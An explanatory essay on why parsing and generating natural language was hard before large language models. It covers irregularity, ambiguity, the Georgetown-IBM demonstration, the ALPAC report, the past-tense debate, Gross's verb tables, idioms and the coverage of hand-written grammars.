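# Why parsing and generating natural language was hard before large language models

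## Parsing, generation and the attempts to automate them

Natural language processing is the branch of computing that deals with human languages such as English or Russian. Two tasks are central to the field. Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, usually as a tree. Generation means producing sentences from a table of data, a formal representation of a meaning, or a prompt. Translation, the first large application, involves some of both, since a program has to work out the structure of the source sentence and then build a sentence in another language. For about sixty years, programs for these tasks worked only in narrow domains or made frequent errors. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text, now do most of this work fluently, and in hindsight it is not obvious why it was so hard.

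### A grammar of five rules

Many of the older programs relied on context-free rules. A context-free rule lets a program replace one category with a sequence of categories or words, whatever surrounds it. Five such rules are enough for the sentence "Dogs chase cats":

```
S  → NP VP
VP → V NP
NP → dogs
NP → cats
V  → chase
```

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and V for verb. A parser can start from the words and apply the rules from right to left. "Dogs" and "cats" are noun phrases and "chase" is a verb; the verb and the noun phrase after it make up a verb phrase; the first noun phrase and the verb phrase make up a sentence. The record of these steps is the parse tree:

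```
S
├─ NP   dogs
└─ VP
   ├─ V    chase
   └─ NP   cats
```

"Chase dogs cats" has no tree because no sequence of steps leads from those words, in that order, to S. A program can also produce sentences by starting from S and applying the rules from left to right. With this grammar, it can produce exactly four, including "Cats chase cats". This is generation only in a limited sense, because the rules give no basis for choosing among them.

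The tree above is a constituency tree, which groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. *Dependency Parsing*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2021), defines a dependency tree as a set of directed relations between pairs of words, with no phrases. In a dependency tree, "dogs" and "cats" both attach directly to "chase", "dogs" as its subject and "cats" as its object.

### Four separate difficulties

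A usable grammar of English needs far more than five rules. Grammars of that size have at least four different problems, which are commonly attributed to a single cause, the irregularity of language.

An irregular case is one that no general rule predicts, so a program must store it as a separate item. An early example is "charleyhorse", which IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) singled out as illogical and unpredictable. Charley is a nickname and a horse is an animal, but a charley horse is a cramp in the leg.

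Ambiguity is the opposite problem, where the rules work but give too many answers. In "I see the man with the telescope", a shortened form of the textbook example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the man may be carrying the telescope or the speaker may be looking through it. Each reading has its own grammatical tree.

Rare words can also cause difficulty, even in simple sentences. In "The tradescantia wilted", the subject is a regular noun with one ordinary meaning (a genus of plants). But a program whose dictionary or training text lacks the word has no direct evidence even that it is a noun.

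The last problem is missing knowledge, where the text does not state what the reader needs. The encyclopedia's example is a letter of recommendation that praises only the candidate's punctuality. Every word in such a letter may be common and every sentence may have a single parse, but a reader who knows what these letters usually contain will still infer something the writer left out.

These problems can occur together. For instance, choosing between the two telescope trees may require knowing who had a telescope. But the problems are distinct, since an irregular word can be extremely common, like "went", and a rare word can be regular, like "tradescantia". A remedy for one problem can be useless for another. A longer list of exceptions will handle "charleyhorse" but will not help choose between the telescope trees.

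### Why early workers expected quick success

The idea of machine translation grew partly out of wartime code-breaking. In March 1947 Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed science funding at the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and suggested treating a Russian article as English text "coded in some strange symbols". Wiener replied that he feared the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any such scheme to be very hopeful. Manning's *History of Natural Language Processing*, a Stanford lecture, quotes both letters.

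By 1946 computers could carry out long calculations that people had regarded as the privilege of human intelligence, so translation seemed a suitable next task to automate, as Bar-Hillel recalled in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962). Linguists gave little warning of the difficulty. Most of them in the mid-1950s believed that the sentences people ordinarily utter are mostly syntactically unambiguous, according to *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC's review of the field for the US government. If they had been right, a parser would have needed only a sufficiently complete set of rules.

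The first results also came easily. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who in 1952 was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on automatic translation, wrote in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that researchers solved many problems quickly and came to feel that a working system was "just around the corner". But these were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Bar-Hillel (1953) already thought that highly accurate, fully automatic translation was out of the question in the near future. By 1960 he was arguing that it was unattainable altogether, because a translator needs knowledge of the world that a program would lack.

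### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations in six or seven seconds each. One translation read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had attended the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed a public experiment. His colleague Paul Garvin did the linguistic work, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program.

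Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructed how the system worked. The dictionary held 250 items, counting stems and endings separately, and each had at most two English equivalents. The items carried numerical codes, which triggered one of six rules. One rule copied the English equivalent. The other five checked a neighbouring item for a particular code and, depending on the result, chose between the equivalents, left a word out or reversed the order of two words.

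For example, the program split the Russian word *ugla*, "of an angle", into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*. Two Russian words share this stem, so it had two English equivalents, "coal" and "angle". It also had a code that made the program check the next item for either 221 or 222. The ending *-a* carried 222, which selected "angle", while *-ya* would have selected "coal". The ending *-a* also had a rule code that made the program translate it as "of" and put that word before the noun.

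The program made real decisions, but it had nothing like the grammar of dogs and cats above. It had no categories such as noun or verb, had no representation of phrases, and could look only at adjacent items. The team avoided some difficulties by putting whole verb forms such as "is determined" into the dictionary as single entries and by leaving out questions, negatives and subordinate clauses. Most of the sentences were variations on a few patterns from chemistry ("Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes"). About twenty, on law, politics and other general subjects, were more complex, and the journalists mostly quoted these. Hutchins found that the team had designed dictionary entries and codes specially for them.

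The story reached the front page of the *New York Times*, where Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. This was a reasonable claim about storage, but storage was not the obstacle. Ubell (1954), in *It's all done by machine*, reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that "no human mind intervened" once the Russian words were in, but people had intervened beforehand, sentence by sentence.

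IBM was more careful in places. Its press release called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and quoted Dostert's warning that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. It also included his forecast that translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three years", and his estimate that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules.

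Other research groups disliked the publicity and objected to presenting prepared sentences as translations. Funding still came, though not immediately. Georgetown received its first large grant in June 1956, and within a few months its enlarged team had abandoned the coding method of 1954. Bar-Hillel estimated that the whole field had employed the equivalent of about three full-time researchers in 1952, on some $10,000 a year. For the end of 1958, he estimated 200 to 250 people and $3 million.

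### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the American agencies that paid for this work wanted to know what it was producing. At their request the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and given it up. The committee saw the purpose of the research as practical, so it spent the first half of its report, published in November 1966, on whether the government needed more translation.

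The 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation found no shortage of translators in the United States. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators on its Washington rolls and no requests for a full-time translator. Machine translation corrected by human editors cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside translators.

ALPAC defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text without human translation or editing. It concluded that, by this definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and "none is in immediate prospect". Its evidence included a reading test by the American Institutes for Research, which compared readers of uncorrected machine output with readers of human translations of the same Russian documents. In physics, those reading machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21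 percent slower, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. In the earth sciences, the figures were 16, 21 and 25 percent. When an editor corrected the machine output, the comprehension gap narrowed to 13 percent in physics, but only to 23 percent in the earth sciences.

The committee also printed extracts from four systems' translations of one Russian article on space biology, which show most of the difficulties described above. The Russian name for guinea pigs literally means something like "sea piglets", and one system treated this irregular expression as a regular one and printed "the maritime piglets". Another chose the wrong meanings for two ambiguous nouns and turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". Two of the four left the word for tradescantia in Russian. On missing knowledge, the committee quoted Victor Yngve, head of the translation project at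 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote in 1964 that the work had met "a semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would have to wait until the machine could "understand" its text.

ALPAC invited readers to compare these extracts with the more readable sentences of 1954, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". The comparison was an unfair measure of progress because, as Hutchins (1996) pointed out in *ALPAC*, the later systems were general ones, two of them still experimental, working on unprepared text, while the 1954 program was built to handle a fixed set of sentences. But it does show that a good demonstration on chosen sentences had revealed little about performance on ordinary ones. Pierce drew much the same lesson in a statement printed with the report. He said that work with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive", and that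 the real problems appeared only above a certain size of grammar, dictionary and text collection.

The committee thought the most important result of the effort was a discovery about language. When researchers ran parsers with reasonable grammars on ordinary sentences, the programs showed every analysis the grammars allowed, and linguists had to give up the belief that most sentences have only one. The committee therefore recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for it. For translation, the committee recommended better aids for human translators.

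The ALPAC report's effect was harsher than its recommendations. According to Hutchins, it ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years and gave the public and other scientists the impression that the task was hopeless. But he also noted that projects in Detroit and Texas continued into the 1970s, that Georgetown's funding had already stopped in 1963, and that the $20 million ALPAC said the government had spent on translation and related subjects probably included only $12 to $13 million for machine translation research in the United States. Sparck Jones (1994), in *Natural Language Processing*, noted that by the end of the 1960s a few systems were producing output that their customers found useful, although none had much scope or quality.

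### Chronology

The periods below roughly follow those of Manning, with transformers listed separately.

- 1947–1969, early exploration: Warren Weaver's letter, 1947; the Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 1954; Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures*, 1957; Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, 1966; the ALPAC report, 1966.
- 1970–1992, hand-built symbolic systems: Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, 1970; William Woods's augmented transition networks, 1970, and LUNAR, 1972; Hiyan Alshawi's Core Language Engine, 1992.
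- About 1990–2012, statistical methods: Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer's group at IBM; Mitchell Marcus and colleagues' Penn Treebank, 1993.
- From about 2013, neural networks: Tomas Mikolov and colleagues' word2vec, 2013; Ilya Sutskever and colleagues' encoder-decoder network, 2014.
- From 2017, transformers: Ashish Vaswani and colleagues' transformer, 2017; Jacob Devlin and colleagues' BERT, 2019; Tom Brown and colleagues' GPT-3, 2020; OpenAI's ChatGPT, 2022.

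## Irregularity in words, phrases and constructions

Irregular items are those that no general rule predicts. They include single words, phrases and whole sentence patterns, and some are more irregular than others. English speakers given the invented verb *wug* readily produce the past tense *wugged*, but someone who knew every other English verb could not work out *went* from *go*.

A rule can be complicated and still be regular. In speech, the regular English past tense has three endings, and the last sound of the verb always determines which one is used, even for new verbs. After a *t* or *d* sound, the ending is a separate syllable, as in *patted*. After other voiceless consonants it is a *t* sound, as in *sacked*, and after everything else it is a *d* sound, as in *sagged*.

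Wu, Cotterell and O'Donnell (2019), in *Morphological Irregularity Correlates with Frequency*, turned the idea of irregularity into a measurement. They remove every form of a word from the data, train a model on the rest of the language, and then ask what probability *p* the model gives to the correct form. The degree of irregularity is

```
irregularity = −log( p / (1 − p) )
```

With natural logarithms, a form that the model predicts with probability 0.99 scores −4.6, one with probability 0.5 scores 0, and one with probability 0.01 scores +4.6. Removing the word matters because any adult speaker fully expects *went*. Its other forms must also be removed, since *rang* would help the model predict *rung*. Pairs such as *ring* and *rang*, which follow a small pattern shared by *sing* and *sang*, can get intermediate scores.

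The scores agreed fairly well with linguists' labels for English past tenses, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.56 on two sets of verbs. They also help separate irregularity from complexity. Armenian words in the sample had 31 forms on average, yet the model got 95 percent of the forms right for words it had never seen. For Basque it got 1 percent, but how predictable a form is depends on the learner and its data, and the Basque data covered only 26 words, so the figure probably reflects the small sample more than the language.

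Across 28 languages, Wu and colleagues found that frequent words are more likely to be irregular. The pattern was stronger when they averaged irregularity scores over all the forms of a word. This helps people who build language programs, because they tend to encounter the most irregular words early and often.

### The past-tense debate

A standard list of 4,253 English verbs contains 218 irregular ones. Any computer can store 218 exceptions, so the past tense was never a serious obstacle to parsing or generation. Researchers have argued about it for decades because it is a small, tidy case of the larger question of whether a learner needs explicit rules and a separate list of exceptions or can learn both by a single mechanism.

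In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland accepted that rules are useful for describing what speakers say, but doubted that speakers must have those rules in their heads. They built a neural network without any. Kirov and Cotterell explain in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) that the network had a fixed number of inputs, so it could not take in words of different lengths directly. It represented a word as the set of its three-sound sequences, with # marking the word's edges, so *cat* became #ka, kat and at#. It then broke these sequences down into phonetic features, such as whether a sound is voiced.

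A single layer of adjustable weights linked the features of a verb's stem to those of its past tense. Training changed the weights whenever the network predicted a feature wrongly. To turn the output back into a word, the researchers drew up a list of likely candidates for each test verb, such as *broke* and *braked* for *break*, and chose the one whose features came closest to the output.

The network learned from 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular. It produced many correct past tenses for both regular and irregular verbs, and for a time it made errors like those of children, who may say *went*, then *goed*, then *went* again.

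The cognitive scientists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique in 1988. They estimated that the network's top choice was the right past tense for only about 67 percent of verbs. The network made some mistakes that children rarely make, including blends such as *ated* and irregular forms of regular verbs, such as *pang* for *pinged*. Representing words as three-sound sequences also lost information. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but both words contain exactly the same sequences. *Slit* and *silt* have no sequence in common, so the network treated them as unrelated.

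Pinker and Prince also attributed the network's childlike errors to the order of its training. The researchers had trained it on irregular verbs before adding a large number of regular ones, whereas the proportions of regular and irregular verbs in the speech that children hear stay constant. Pinker and Prince proposed that people apply a rule to regular verbs and look up irregular ones in memory.

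Pinker and Prince's critique was concerned with what people learn and how they learn it, though many readers took it as a verdict on neural networks in general. In a reply to one commentator, Pinker and Prince said they had never claimed that such networks could not learn the past tense in principle. Later networks did learn the verbs, but it is not clear that they learned them as people do.

Kirov and Cotterell used an encoder-decoder network, in which one part reads a verb sound by sound and another writes its past tense the same way. It did not need three-sound sequences or hand-made candidates. They trained it on most of a list of 4,039 verbs and kept the rest for testing. It got 99.8 percent of the training verbs right, including nearly all the irregular ones, and about 99 percent of the regular verbs it had not seen.

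The network got fewer than a third of unseen irregular verbs right, and those were mostly prefixed relatives of training verbs, such as *retold*. Its mistakes were all regular forms such as *throwed*. Nobody should expect much better, since a past tense that a learner could reliably predict from other verbs would not be irregular. The network also made no blends like *ated*. A rule-learning program that Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes built in 2003 got every regular verb right in the same test but never preferred an irregular form, even for verbs in its training data.

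Such a network can also be judged by how closely it resembles a human speaker. Albright and Hayes had asked people for the past tense of invented verbs such as *rife*, for which some say *rifed* and others *rofe*. A good model of speakers should give more popular forms higher probabilities. Kirov and Cotterell reported rank correlations between probability and popularity of 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, somewhat better than the rule learner's 0.35 and 0.36.

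Those figures came from one trained network. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019, *Are we there yet?*) trained twenty such networks from different random starting points, and the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Pooling fifty networks, with each treated as one person, raised the regular figure to 0.45 but left the irregular one at 0.19. The old rule learner matched people better on six of eight measures.

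The networks matched people best after ten passes through the data, when they got only 6.5 percent of the real irregular verbs right. Corkery and colleagues confirmed that the networks learn the verbs almost perfectly, so the 1988 complaint about accuracy no longer applies, though the one about psychology still does.

*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tests five transformer networks on a Spanish verb pattern. In verbs such as *poner*, "to put", the form for "I put" (*pongo*) shares an unusual stem with the whole subjunctive (*ponga*, *pongas*), while the other present-tense forms have the ordinary stem (*pones*, *pone*). The networks learned the pattern, but none extended it as people do. These were small models built for the task, so the result does not directly apply to large language models.

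The sequence of childlike errors now has a better explanation than a change in training data. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, trained networks on a constant mixture of examples from a smooth curve, with one stretch shifted upwards by 0.8 as the exception. The networks first learned a shift of about 0.65, which fell to 0.43 as they learned the rest of the curve and then recovered. The drop was about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5 percent of the data and almost nothing at 40 percent. It did not appear for one of the four curves in the study. So a network can lose an exception and regain it without a special training schedule, although a numerical curve is very different from a child's vocabulary.

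Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the debate, but they thought the 1986 network had shifted attention towards the statistical structure of language.

### How many exceptions a rule can bear

In 2016 the linguist Charles Yang proposed the tolerance principle, an exact limit on how many exceptions a rule can have if speakers are to extend it to new items. Under this principle, a rule that could apply to N items can have at most N/ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 100 the limit is about 21.7, so the rule can have 21 exceptions but not 22. The share of exceptions allowed falls as N grows, from 43 percent when N is 10 to 14 percent when N is 1,000.

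The formula comes from an argument about speed. Yang assumes that speakers check a list of exceptions, the most frequent first, before they apply a rule, so every exception delays every regular word. With *e* exceptions, a regular word takes about *e* steps. Without a rule, speakers would store all N items in one list, also ordered by frequency. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word is a tenth as common as the first, so finding a word in the full list takes about N/ln N steps on average. The rule therefore saves time only while *e* is below roughly N/ln N.

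English verbs pass the test easily if N is the list of 4,253, which has 218 exceptions against a limit of 509. But they fail on the 506 verbs of the 1986 experiment, which include 98 exceptions against a limit of 81. Yang's theory can account for this failure, because it predicts that children will start to say *goed* only once they know enough regular verbs. But testing the theory then requires knowing which words a child knows, and a modest error there can reverse the result.

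The main objection is that the principle makes a rule either productive or not, whereas speakers' behaviour varies by degree. In experiments by Albright and Hayes, people were more willing to give the regular ending to some invented verbs than to others, depending on which real verbs the invented ones resembled. A threshold on the number of exceptions does not predict those differences. Supporters can answer that the threshold determines whether a rule exists and that other factors shape its use, but the formula then explains less of what speakers do.

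### Gross's tables of French verbs

Irregular past tenses are few enough to list. The sentence patterns in which each verb can appear are a much larger problem, and Maurice Gross, a linguist at the University of Paris 7, spent decades recording them for French.

Gross's team drew up tables with a row for each verb and a column for each property, usually a sentence pattern such as "takes a direct object", "takes an object with *à*" or "has a passive". Six to ten linguists judged whether each verb could occur in each pattern and entered a plus or a minus. *Concerner* and *regarder* can both mean "to concern" and take a direct object, but only *concerner* has a passive in this sense. Gross found a similar contrast in English, accepting "The house was abandoned by Bob" but not "The house was left by Bob". The team left out technical and obsolete verbs because its members could not trust their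 judgements of them.

Two verbs belonged to the same class if their rows were identical. Gross's *Lexicon-Grammar and the Syntactic Analysis of French* (1984) reported about 8,000 classes for 10,000 verbs and 500 properties, an average of 1.25 verbs per class. Ten years later, his *Constructing Lexicon-Grammars* reported about 9,000 classes for 12,000 verbs, using roughly 300 standard properties. Gross concluded that "no two verbs have the same set of syntactic properties". No two columns were identical either, which he took to mean that every transformation, such as active to passive, has exceptions.

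The counts don't show that every verb is unique, since 12,000 verbs in 9,000 classes must include some with identical properties. Gross argued that linguists can always find another property to separate such verbs. The result therefore depends heavily on how finely they draw the properties. Adding a property can split a class but never merge two, so the number of classes can never fall. Fourteen yes-or-no properties allow 16,384 combinations, enough to give each of the 12,000 verbs its own.

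Coarser properties give far fewer classes. In Gross's 1984 figures, all 10,000 verbs fall into ten classes, the largest with 3,700 members, when sorted only by how many objects they take and whether *à* or *de* introduces them. A program that only needs to find the objects in a sentence can often manage with these ten classes, but one that must never produce a bad passive needs many more.

Errors of judgement also raise the count. Suppose a table has forty properties, the average in 1984, and the linguists get one entry in a hundred wrong at random. Two verbs that behave identically would then receive different rows about 55 percent of the time. Gross tried to keep only judgements that his colleagues could reproduce, but even small amounts of noise would produce near-uniqueness.

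These doubts do not affect other results in the tables. About 3,500 French verbs take a clause with *que* ("that") or an infinitive, and some 3,000 of them take both, so a verb that takes one usually takes the other. No verb takes three objects. Gross warned against treating his counts as a precise measure of irregularity, and noted that verbs still form natural classes whose members share most of their properties.

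The tables are strong evidence that grammarians had underestimated the detail. Under one textbook rule, the pronoun *lui*, placed before the verb, can replace *à* and a person, so that *Max obéit à Bob*, "Max obeys Bob", becomes *Max lui obéit*. *Penser*, "to think", is supposedly an exception. When Gross's team went through the dictionary, they found about fifty verbs like *obéir* and twenty like *penser*. Gross saw no reason to call one group the rule and the other the exceptions. The rule also fails the tolerance principle, which allows at most sixteen exceptions among seventy verbs.

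A rule such as VP → V NP, which lets any verb take any noun phrase as its object, is therefore too loose for a parser. The dictionary has to list which patterns each verb allows, and someone has to compile that information or find a way to learn it.

### Multiword expressions

The problem grows again when the unit to learn is a phrase. A multiword expression is a combination of words with at least one property that cannot be predicted from its parts. Gross collected more than 20,000 French sentence patterns with at least one frozen part, such as the French counterparts of "take the bull by the horns" and "the game is not worth the candle", compared with 12,000 ordinary verbs. The totals are not strictly comparable, because he included clichés and proverbs among the patterns, but they suggest that idioms are too numerous to treat as marginal.

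Multiword expressions differ in how much they can change. A classification from 2002 that became standard in computational linguistics has four types:

| Type | Examples | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | *by and large*, *ad hoc* | Nothing |
| Semi-fixed | *kick the bucket*, *car park* | Endings: *kicked the bucket*, *car parks* |
| Syntactically flexible | *look up*, *spill the beans*, *take a walk* | Endings, word order and added words: *look the number up*, *the beans were spilled*, *take a long walk* |
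| Institutionalised | *salt and pepper*, *traffic light* | The grammar is ordinary, but speakers strongly prefer this wording to others such as *pepper and salt* |

The simplest treatment is to enter each expression in the dictionary as a word with spaces. This works for *by and large*, but the program will miss *kicks the bucket* and *kicked the bucket* unless the dictionary lists every form. For *look up*, the list would be endless, since any noun phrase can come between the two words, as in "look the number of the nearest open pharmacy up".

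A list of fixed strings also doesn't record what related expressions have in common. Gross gives the example of "beat the hell out of Bob", "whale the tar out of Bob" and "lick the daylights out of Bob". Three verbs and five nouns combine to give fifteen such expressions, all with the same meaning. A list needs an entry for each, while a learner, by Gross's count, has to remember one pattern and eight words. Adding two verbs and two nouns would lengthen the list to 35 entries.

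The opposite treatment is to let the ordinary rules of grammar build the phrase from its parts. For *kick the bucket*, the rules produce the right tree but only the literal meaning, to strike a pail. They produce no tree for *by and large*, because *and* normally joins words of the same kind, and *by* is a preposition while *large* is an adjective.

General rules also produce combinations that speakers reject, which linguists call overgeneration. English speakers can *call*, *ring* or *phone* somebody *up*, but they do not *telephone* somebody *up*. They *make* a mistake and *take* a walk, but they do not *take* a mistake or *make* a walk. Tightening a rule reduces overgeneration but makes the rule miss more of the combinations that speakers do use.

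Even a flexible idiom may have rigid parts. "Bob crossed his fingers" has the passive "Bob's fingers are crossed" and the variant "Bob kept his fingers crossed", but the fingers must be Bob's own. "Bob crossed Eva's fingers" is a normal sentence with only a literal meaning. An adequate dictionary entry has to record this restriction while letting the rest of the sentence vary.

Most idioms are also ambiguous because they can be read literally. Gross thought this mattered little in practice because the literal reading is almost always absurd in context. A reader can recognize the absurdity, but a program that can't interpret context would need a rule to prefer the idiom.

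Grammar writers usually handled each type differently. They could store fixed expressions whole, mark which word of a semi-fixed expression takes endings, and write an entry for *look* that requires *up* somewhere later in the sentence. These methods work for any expression that has an entry.

### Constructions with open slots

Some patterns fit neither the dictionary nor the general grammar, because they combine a few set words with slots that speakers fill freely. Many linguists describe them as constructions. A construction is a learned pairing of a form with a meaning or use, and the term covers everything from a fixed idiom to a general sentence pattern. "The more, the merrier" is a well-known example of a half-regular one:

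```
the  comparative  (clause)       the  comparative  (clause)

the  more                        the  merrier
the  longer       you wait,      the  colder       the soup gets
```

In "the longer you wait, the colder the soup gets", the word *the* at the start of each half is fixed, and it is not the ordinary article, which would need a noun after it. Each half must also contain a comparative, so "the long you wait, the cold the soup gets" is impossible. The first half gives the cause or condition and the second gives what varies with it, so reversing "the more, the merrier" would suggest that cheerfulness attracts a crowd. The pattern as a whole expresses this relation, rather than any single word in it.

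The comparatives can be adjectives, adverbs or longer phrases such as "the fewer mistakes". The clause after each one is optional, can be any length and follows ordinary grammar internally. Even the position of the comparative is partly regular, because "you wait longer" becomes "the longer you wait" much as a question phrase moves to the front in "how long did you wait?"

Sentences like "The more, the merrier" cannot all be listed, because there are infinitely many. A grammar whose only rule for sentences is S → NP VP cannot parse them either if, like this example, they have no verb. A grammar writer can add a special rule that includes the word *the* twice and specifies what the construction means. This rule is as general as any other within that construction, but it is of no use elsewhere.

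Such special rules can also remove irregularity that seemed to belong to individual words. "He gambled his family out of business" is a possible sentence, although "He gambled his family" is not. Gross derived it by a rule from sentences of the type "He put his family out of business by gambling". The same rule covers *eat* and *drink*, which occur in the same pattern, so a table of verbs need not record a second, peculiar use for each verb. He treated "They tunnelled their way into the bank" similarly. In French, rules of this kind replaced more than 1,000 complex entries in his tables with simple ones.

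## Coverage of hand-written grammars

When a grammar cannot parse a sentence such as "The more, the merrier", its writer can add a rule or a dictionary entry. From the 1960s on, several research groups tried to describe most of a language this way. The usual measure of their progress is coverage, the share of real sentences that a grammar can analyse in at least one way.

High coverage means little by itself. A grammar that accepted any sequence of words would have perfect coverage, but it would also accept "chase dogs cats". This is an extreme case of overgeneration, which also includes giving wrong analyses to grammatical sentences. In practice, wrong analyses cause more trouble than accepting nonsense does, because people seldom give a parser nonsense.

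For this reason, Zamaraeva, Allegue and Gómez-Rodríguez (2024), in *Spanish Resource Grammar version 2023*, distinguish coverage from accuracy, which is the share of grammatical sentences that receive the intended analysis. Coverage also depends on the parser. The researchers covered 92 percent of Spanish news text with a grammar that had previously covered 74 percent, and they attribute the gain to a faster parser that timed out less often.

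Adding a rule to increase a grammar's coverage can also increase overgeneration, because the rule applies wherever its conditions hold, including in sentences its writer never had in mind. Flickinger and Bond (2003), in *A two-rule analysis of measure noun phrases*, measured this effect for one rule. In "ten feet long", the words "ten feet" stand where English normally has a word like "very". The ordinary rules for noun phrases do not allow this, so Flickinger and Bond wrote a special one. In 3,000 sentences of dialogue, the rule contributed to the preferred analysis 23 times, in sentences such as "I attended a two hour meeting". It also produced unwanted analyses of 120 other utterances, about five for every useful application. One was "I attended a meeting later", where the rule lets "meeting" serve as a unit of time, as "hour" does in "an hour later".

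### The Harvard analyzer

Kuno and Oettinger's *Syntactic Structure and Ambiguity of English* (1963) describes one of the first large grammars that a computer could run. Their program at Harvard University had about 2,100 rules and 133 word classes, and they designed it to accept most sentences in scientific papers.

The program read a sentence from left to right and kept a list of what it still expected to find. Each rule matched the first item on the list with the class of the next word and replaced that item with new expectations, or with nothing. For "The summer came." the list changes as follows:

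| Word read | Class | Still expected |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | sentence |
| The | article | rest of subject, predicate, period |
| summer | noun | predicate, period |
| came | intransitive verb | period |
| . | period | nothing |

Often several rules matched, so the program made a copy of the list for each rule and extended every copy. It dropped a copy when no rule matched the next word. Words with more than one class, such as "increase", led to more copies. Each copy that was empty after the final period represented a complete parse, so the program found every analysis that the grammar allowed.

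Most copies failed to produce an analysis, and the program had several tests for dropping them early. For a test sentence beginning "The increase in flow stress was attributed to vacancies", it abandoned 550 paths because too few words remained to supply everything they still required, 155 because they implied structures nested too deeply, and 14 because a subject and verb disagreed in number. One analysis remained, and the whole process took less than six seconds.

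Kuno and Oettinger did not expect the grammar to become unmanageably large. They had no difficulty adding rules for sentences that earlier versions rejected, and they had cut the grammar from 3,500 rules to 2,100 while making it somewhat more powerful. Of the 1,400 rules saved, 900 came from a shorthand that combined pairs of rules, so the reduction was partly notational. They considered ambiguity the "most serious problem". A grammar has to allow the real ambiguities of English without adding others, and it was often hard to tell them apart.

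Their treatment of the comma shows what this meant in practice. English writers sometimes put a comma between two joined noun phrases, as in "She thanked her editor, and her husband." Kuno and Oettinger could easily have written a rule for this pattern, but they left it out because of its effect on sentences like "Time passes, and the world changes." With the rule, the program would have found two absurd analyses of that sentence:

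- "Time passes" is a compound noun, like "mountain passes", and "time passes, and the world" is the subject of "changes".
- "Time" is a command to measure how long something takes, and its object is "passes, and the world changes", with "world changes" as another compound noun.

Sentences that join two clauses with a comma and "and" are very common, so the rule would have done more harm than good. Without it, the program could not analyze the sentence about the editor correctly. For similar reasons, the grammar lacked a rule needed for "I like wine imported from France, beer from Germany and sake from Japan."

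Finer word classes can remove wrong analyses with less loss of coverage. The program found five analyses of a sentence that began "Slime formation is dependent on size of particles", and three followed the pattern of "The fact is smoking kills". A separate class for nouns like "fact", "plan" and "idea" would have ruled out all three, since "formation" is not that kind of noun.

But new classes need new rules. In *Syntactic Analysis of Natural Language*, Sager cited Kuno's own estimate that refining the Harvard grammar considerably would take about ten times as many rules. Sager was promoting a rival method, which she expected to need only several hundred additional restrictions. Even so, Kuno's estimate is a reason to temper the confidence of 1963, since the grammar could stay small only if its users accepted the ambiguity.

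### A test on 20,000 strings

Kuno and Oettinger discussed the analyzer's output sentence by sentence. A test published in 2004 gives a better idea of how a hand-written grammar performed on unselected text. The test used the English Resource Grammar, which researchers at Stanford University began in the early 1990s. It is now probably the largest grammar of its kind. Its developers aim for precision, meaning it should reject ungrammatical strings, and every analysis includes a representation of the sentence's meaning.

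The version in the test had 77 rules for building phrases and about 10,500 dictionary entries, including about 3,000 multiword expressions. It needed far fewer rules than the Harvard analyzer because most of the detail was in the dictionary, which divided words into about 600 types. Its writers had developed it mainly on conversations about scheduling meetings and emails about online shopping.

Baldwin, Bender and colleagues tested the grammar in *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*. They took 20,000 random strings from the written part of that corpus, a large collection of British texts. Strings with unknown words other than names or numbers were certain to fail, so the researchers set them aside and tried to parse the rest. The percentages in the second column are from the paper, and multiplying them gives the other two columns.

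| Result | Share of the row above | Share of all strings | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words known | 32% | 32% | 6,400 |
| At least one parse | 57% | 18% | 3,600 |
| A correct parse | 83% | 15% | 3,000 |

The grammar produced a correct analysis for about 15 percent of the sample. This figure is generous, because it counts a string as correct if a person could find the right analysis among all those the grammar produced. Strings of 10 to 20 words had 64 analyses on average, and a program would still have had to choose one.

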